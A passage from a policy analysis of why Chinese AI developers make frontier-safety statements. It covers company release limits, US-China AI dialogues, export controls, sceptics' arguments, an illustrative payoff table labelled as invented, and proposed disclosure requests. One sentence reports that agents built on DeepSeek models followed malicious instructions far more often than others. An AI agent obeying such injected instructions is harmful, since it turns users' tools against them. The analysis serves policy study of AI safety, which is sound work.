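Group pledges take little effort to sign, so it helps to look at what else each company has done. By December 2026, five of the nine had limited a model or its release. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had restricted what their models learned about hacking. DeepSeek had set conditions for publishing weights. Z.ai had held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while security partners tested it. According to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a Concordia AI researcher said this was, to his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds.

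Foreign exposure does not separate the five companies that acted from the four that are not known to have done anything similar. Among the five, Alibaba and Tencent have many foreign shareholders and DeepSeek has none. Among the other four, ByteDance and MiniMax do a great deal of business abroad, while Baidu and 01.AI do little.

The strength and openness of their models better distinguish the companies that acted from those that did not. The five that acted all had models close to the frontier in 2026, and all five usually publish weights, although Alibaba keeps its largest models closed. 01.AI has largely stopped training very large models, and ByteDance offers its best ones mainly as a service, where it can filter requests and block accounts. A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has more reason to consider hacking risks before release. MiniMax is an exception, since it publishes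 weights for capable models and has announced no such limits. This explanation was also fitted to the data after the fact, so it is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been.

Nine companies are too few to support firm conclusions. Only DeepSeek has published a framework, and a measure of exposure unrelated to publishing one would still have a one-in-nine chance of singling it out. The Seoul signatures are slightly more informative. All three signatories were start-ups, but three companies picked at random from the nine would all come from the five start-ups about 12% of the time (10 of the 84 possible trios). The absence of the giants is suggestive, but it would not be a surprising coincidence.

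The nine companies are also not fully independent of one another. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in several of the start-ups, and all nine compete for the same engineers. If companies copy one another, the limits on hacking that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced that autumn are closer to one sacrifice than to three.

The four companies with the most foreign shareholders are also the largest and oldest, so the table can't show whether Alibaba and Tencent didn't sign at Seoul because of their foreign shareholders or because they had nothing to gain from the publicity. Foreign exposure also brings hostility as well as questions about safety. The United States put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, eight months after the company signed at Seoul, which gave other companies little reason to expect a reward for signing.

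A comparison between companies also cannot detect a cause that affects them all equally. If the EU Code put equal pressure on every Chinese developer, that pressure would not show up as a difference between ByteDance and Baidu. The same is true of Xi's speeches. The comparison does count against the narrower claim that particular foreign shareholders or customers led particular companies to make statements on frontier risk.

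ByteDance would be the most useful company to watch. It has more foreign ownership than the other start-ups and private companies, a very large business abroad, and no published position on frontier risk beyond the pledge its cloud unit signed. According to Concordia AI, it had created a new safety department by mid-October 2026. If ByteDance published a detailed frontier framework soon after a European inquiry, while Baidu stayed silent under the same signals from Beijing, the case that foreign pressure influences safety statements would be considerably stronger.

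## What each explanation implies for engaging Chinese companies

Suppose a foreign government, laboratory or charity wants Chinese developers to publish more about frontier risk and withhold models that are too dangerous to release. If the companies follow Beijing, the outsider should try to persuade Chinese officials. If they respond to summits and markets, it should invite companies to summits directly and give buyers specific safety practices to ask for. If Chinese experts bring the ideas to companies, it should help Chinese and foreign scientists stay in contact. Outsiders have tried all three approaches, with quite different results.

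### Officials and standards bodies

If Party signals drive the statements, a line in an official text can reach every company, and persuading a single company achieves little. Outsiders should care more about standards than about leaders' statements, because there is already general encouragement to keep AI under human control.

People engaging Chinese companies can't expect to negotiate over the Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer think TC260 wrote version 2.0 mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. One reason they think so is that TC260 released the text during the CAC's domestic cybersecurity week instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly.

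Foreign organizations can still influence Chinese standards. TC260 invites comments on draft standards and has let some foreign companies into its working groups since 2016. China also takes part in the ISO and IEC committee that writes international AI standards, and has adopted that committee's standard on AI management systems as a national one. A method for testing models could enter Chinese standards the same way, without looking like a foreign demand. The best opportunity is probably the mandatory standard for AI agents that officials are drafting, since companies will have to follow it. But Chinese standards bodies also write the content-safety rules, so foreign help with testing could make political censorship more effective.

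Governments can also talk to each other. The United States and China have discussed AI several times since 2024:

| Date | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Each side airs its complaints; no joint text, no known second round |
| 16 Nov 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Both say that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| Sep 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng hold an AI dialogue during trade talks | Agreement to set up an incident channel and meet again |
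| 25 Sep 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Washington | Both governments announce the regular dialogue and the channel |
| 19 Nov 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Spoken understanding that humans must be involved in major military decisions |
| 27 Nov 2026 | Date set for the next AI dialogue | Unclear whether it took place |

Little of this gives a company anything to act on. The nuclear statement concerns armed forces, and so does the Shenzhen understanding, which Bessent described on television. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that Washington has not explained how much human involvement is enough, so a commander might have to approve each strike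 or only the whole operation.

Xi's own words in Shenzhen were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that he called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Chinese companies had heard much the same from him in July.

The incident channel could matter more to developers, because their models would cause the incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. It isn't clear whether a Chinese company would have to tell anyone if its AI agent broke into an American hospital network.

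The most relevant item is the exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" that Bessent said he expected between the two sides, in a speech reported on 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Two weeks later Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, argued in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If the governments agreed on even a short list of tests, TC260 or CAICT could turn it into something for companies to follow, which would be a good test of the Beijing explanation.

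The choice of officials makes this harder. The Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), says the dialogue falls under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, and United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, names He and Bessent as its leaders. The CAC and MIIT, which oversee the texts that companies sign and follow, do not lead it. AI talks may also stall whenever trade talks do. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that progress was easier on farm trade than on AI and chip controls.

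### Invitations, buyers and market rules

If summits drive the statements, organisers could get more of them by inviting more Chinese companies and giving them a text to sign. This approach produced three signatures on the Seoul commitments, but none of the three companies is known to have published the framework it promised. The companies got their publicity when they signed, so they had little left to gain from publishing the frameworks.

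Organisers could instead list a company only after it has published its framework, though fewer companies would probably join. Zhipu might not have joined at Seoul on those terms, and its signature at least showed that a Chinese company could accept a red line. Since the need for Beijing's permission may have kept others away, organisers should also send invitations early enough for companies to consult officials.

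Market pressure for safety results is unlikely to come from individual foreign buyers, because most choose Chinese models for price and control. A few intermediaries are better placed to ask for results: cloud companies that host the models, platforms that list them, and industrial groups that build them into products. Any of them could refuse a model unless its developer fills in a short form stating which version it tested, for what, when and with what result. A platform that did this alone might lose developers to its competitors, so the platforms would need to act together or wait for a regulator to ask them all to do it.

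Investors could ask for the same form. Five of the nine main developers have shares listed in Hong Kong, so a disclosure rule there would reach more of them than any foreign fund could. The rule would need Beijing's tolerance, so it would be only partly a market rule. With or without such a rule, investors should ask for test results before they ask for promises, because a report on a completed test carries less legal risk for directors than a pledge to withhold future models.

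The EU's power to fine developers is the strongest market rule available, but its first requests for information have not yet produced a public result.

### Technical exchange

Technical exchange has produced the most detailed documents. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models with British software, Z.ai staff helped write a framework for open-weight models, and DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to evaluate V4 Pro. Unlike the government talks and summit signatures, each of these efforts produced methods or results that other researchers can check.

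Chinese and foreign official safety institutes have done much less together. Members of the international network of institutes have run joint exercises to compare their testing methods, but China is not a member, so the exercises leave out the country whose companies publish many of the most widely downloaded models. There is no known joint test between a member of CnAISDA and a foreign government's institute.

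Open weights offer a simple way around this. A foreign institute and a Chinese laboratory could download the same model, run the same published tests and compare scores. Neither would need the developer's permission or have to share a private model with the other. If their results differed widely, they would know that at least one of them was testing badly before anyone wrote the test into a standard.

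Exchange also helps outsiders notice what Chinese developers are doing. According to The Korea Times, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it. Someone who reads only official texts and company announcements could easily miss that progress.

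Sharing tests of hacking ability is risky because a good test is also good training material for a hacker, so researchers should share methods and scores more freely than their hardest test problems. If the Beijing explanation is right, experts can improve a text but can't get companies to sign it.

### What has closed the channels

In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, and officials are generally reluctant to grant one. The rules do not cover published research or ordinary conversation, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with a BAAI colleague but may need a licence to send unpublished test code. Unpublished material is often the useful part of safety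 testing, because developers can train their models on published tests.

The listing also makes people more cautious than the law requires. A university lawyer who isn't sure what the law prohibits will usually advise staff to stay away. BAAI co-organised the March 2024 meeting in Beijing at which Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for AI, so the list now includes one of the few Chinese institutions with a record of hosting such meetings.

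At least seven of the seventeen original signers of the AIIA pledge are on the US Entity List: Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 360, Fourth Paradigm and Zhipu. Zhipu has responded more than any other Chinese developer to foreign safety initiatives. The Commerce Department cited concerns about China's military and surveillance, and some of the listings may be justified on those grounds, but they make it harder for American safety researchers to work with these companies.

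A 2020 rule on technical standards is a precedent for a partial fix. After the department listed Huawei in 2019, American engineers began to avoid international standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they were unsure what they could say there. The rule allowed them to share technology for standards work, and the department later extended it to other listed organisations. A similar exemption for safety testing would let researchers exchange test methods without giving BAAI access to American chips. It would have to define safety testing narrowly, since a loose definition could cover almost any technical help.

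Washington has also tightened other controls while its talks with Beijing continued. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. Xi still met Trump three days later and raised AI safety himself, so chip controls do not necessarily stop governments from talking. They may have more effect on companies, because a Moonshot executive who has just lost access to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, has little reason to help Americans.

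An American exemption for safety testing would not remove some barriers on the Chinese side. The reported seizure of DeepSeek employees' passports would keep them from attending foreign workshops, and the American business advisory that Beijing objected to warned of travel restrictions on Chinese and foreign executives. Z.ai's decision to send vulnerability findings through state databases also limits what it can tell foreign researchers.

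### The sceptics' case

Sceptics think engagement has produced statements while Chinese models with weak safeguards have spread around the world. They draw heavily on Remler (2026), whose *Red Lines* is the Center for a New American Security's assessment of seven Chinese developers. Remler argues that Chinese AI threatens the United States in two ways. The Party can use the systems directly, for instance in espionage or cyberattacks. The systems also spread through free downloads and low prices, carrying their security flaws and political bias with them even if nobody in Beijing does anything.

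He cites a finding that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on American models. This seems to come from US government tests in 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. He also sees China's AI rules as a tool of political control that is "not about safety in the Western sense", and he thinks no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse a request from the Party. If he is right, a company can keep its safety promises only as long as the Party allows it.

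None of Remler's six recommendations involves talking to Chinese companies or officials. He wants the Commerce Department to assess each new Chinese model within 72 hours of release. By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments, all of them late. He also proposes classified testing, cybersecurity alerts, testing guidance for cloud companies, regular reports on Chinese AI and monthly meetings with allies. Bessent made a related argument in November, saying that staying ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

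The sceptics are right about the signatures. They also have good reason not to credit engagement for the limits on hacking that companies announced in autumn 2026, since there is no sign that a foreign dialogue caused them.

The sceptics' case is weaker on what to do next. An assessment within 72 hours of release would be much better than the current practice, but thousands of people may already have the weights by then. Only the developer or the Chinese government can act before release, so a sceptic who considers open weights the main danger should want some influence over the decision to release them.

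Of Remler's two dangers, engagement is a reasonable response to criminals misusing Chinese models, but a poor one to the Party using them for espionage. If DeepSeek kept its weights private, that could stop a criminal group from downloading its model, and Beijing may well want that too. But DeepSeek's release policy will not stop the Party from using the model.

DeepSeek is also the best example of foreign work having some effect, since much of the method in its policy probably came from abroad. Companies need some method for judging danger before they can act on it, though having one doesn't prove that DeepSeek's policy will keep any model private.

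Very little of what Remler recommends would prevent engagement. Government tests would give Western officials specific findings to raise with Beijing and with developers, and his guidance for cloud companies could supply the common questions that hosting platforms lack. But his recommendations would compete with engagement for money and officials' time, and each extra listing under export rules makes exchange harder.

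### A worked example of choosing a channel

An organisation with a small budget may have to choose one channel. The payoffs below are invented to show how that choice depends on its confidence in each explanation.

| Channel | If Party signals drive the statements | If summits and markets do | If experts carry the ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Company | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Expert exchange | 2 | 2 | 2 |

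If *p* is the probability that the Party explanation is right, the government channel has an expected value of 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Expert exchange always has a value of 2, so the government channel is better only if *p* is above 50%. Likewise, the company channel is better than expert exchange only if the probability of its own explanation is above 50%.

Suppose someone assigns 45% to the Party explanation, 30% to summits and markets, and 25% to experts. The government channel is then worth 1.9, the company channel 1.6 and expert exchange 2. Expert exchange has the highest value even though the expert explanation is the least likely. Dividing the budget equally between governments and companies gives 1.75, also less than expert exchange.

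The answer depends on the payoffs. If the Entity List and travel restrictions reduced the value of expert exchange from 2 to 1.5, the government channel would be the better choice whenever *p* was above 25%. If a government channel based on the wrong explanation achieved nothing, for a payoff of 0 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to about 67%.

I'd be most suspicious of the constant 2.

If Beijing stopped sponsoring the experts, their exchanges would probably be worth much less, and this is most likely to matter if the Party explanation is right. The example also treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive, although different kinds of statement may have different causes. Someone who wants a pledge with many signers could reasonably put *p* higher than someone who wants one company to publish a detailed policy.

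### Requests that make sense under all three explanations

Some requests are worth making whichever explanation is right, because officials, buyers and experts could each support them:

1. Publish safety test results for a named model, no later than its release. The results should identify the exact version, the tests, the date, who ran them and whether the model's safeguards were on. Officials could put the format into a standard, buyers could put it into contracts, and experts could repeat the tests. Companies could start with their flagship models, since few would agree to test every small variant, and leave out details that would help an attacker.
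2. For open-weight models, say whether the tests included retraining the model to remove its refusals. A yes or no is enough to begin with, and it commits the company to nothing.
3. When delaying or restricting a release for safety reasons, say so and name the kind of danger. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, so there is a Chinese precedent.
4. Name a contact for outsiders who find a serious flaw, and promise to reply within a fixed time. This would have helped Mindgard, whose findings Moonshot was slow to take up. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report software vulnerabilities to MIIT within two days, so foreign researchers should assume that the state may learn what they send.

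A request can be easier to accept if its wording matches Chinese policy. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 called for "establishing an AI safety assessment system" in version 2.0 of its Governance Framework. A company that publishes test results can present them as a contribution to that system, even if a foreign buyer asked for them.

Other requests are likely to fail under any of the explanations. Few Chinese executives would risk endorsing a pause in public, and asking a company to admit resident foreign inspectors is no more promising. Anthropic has proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, but Beijing has not. CNA describes a Chinese approach that relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Outside testing is the part that foreigners can most easily join.
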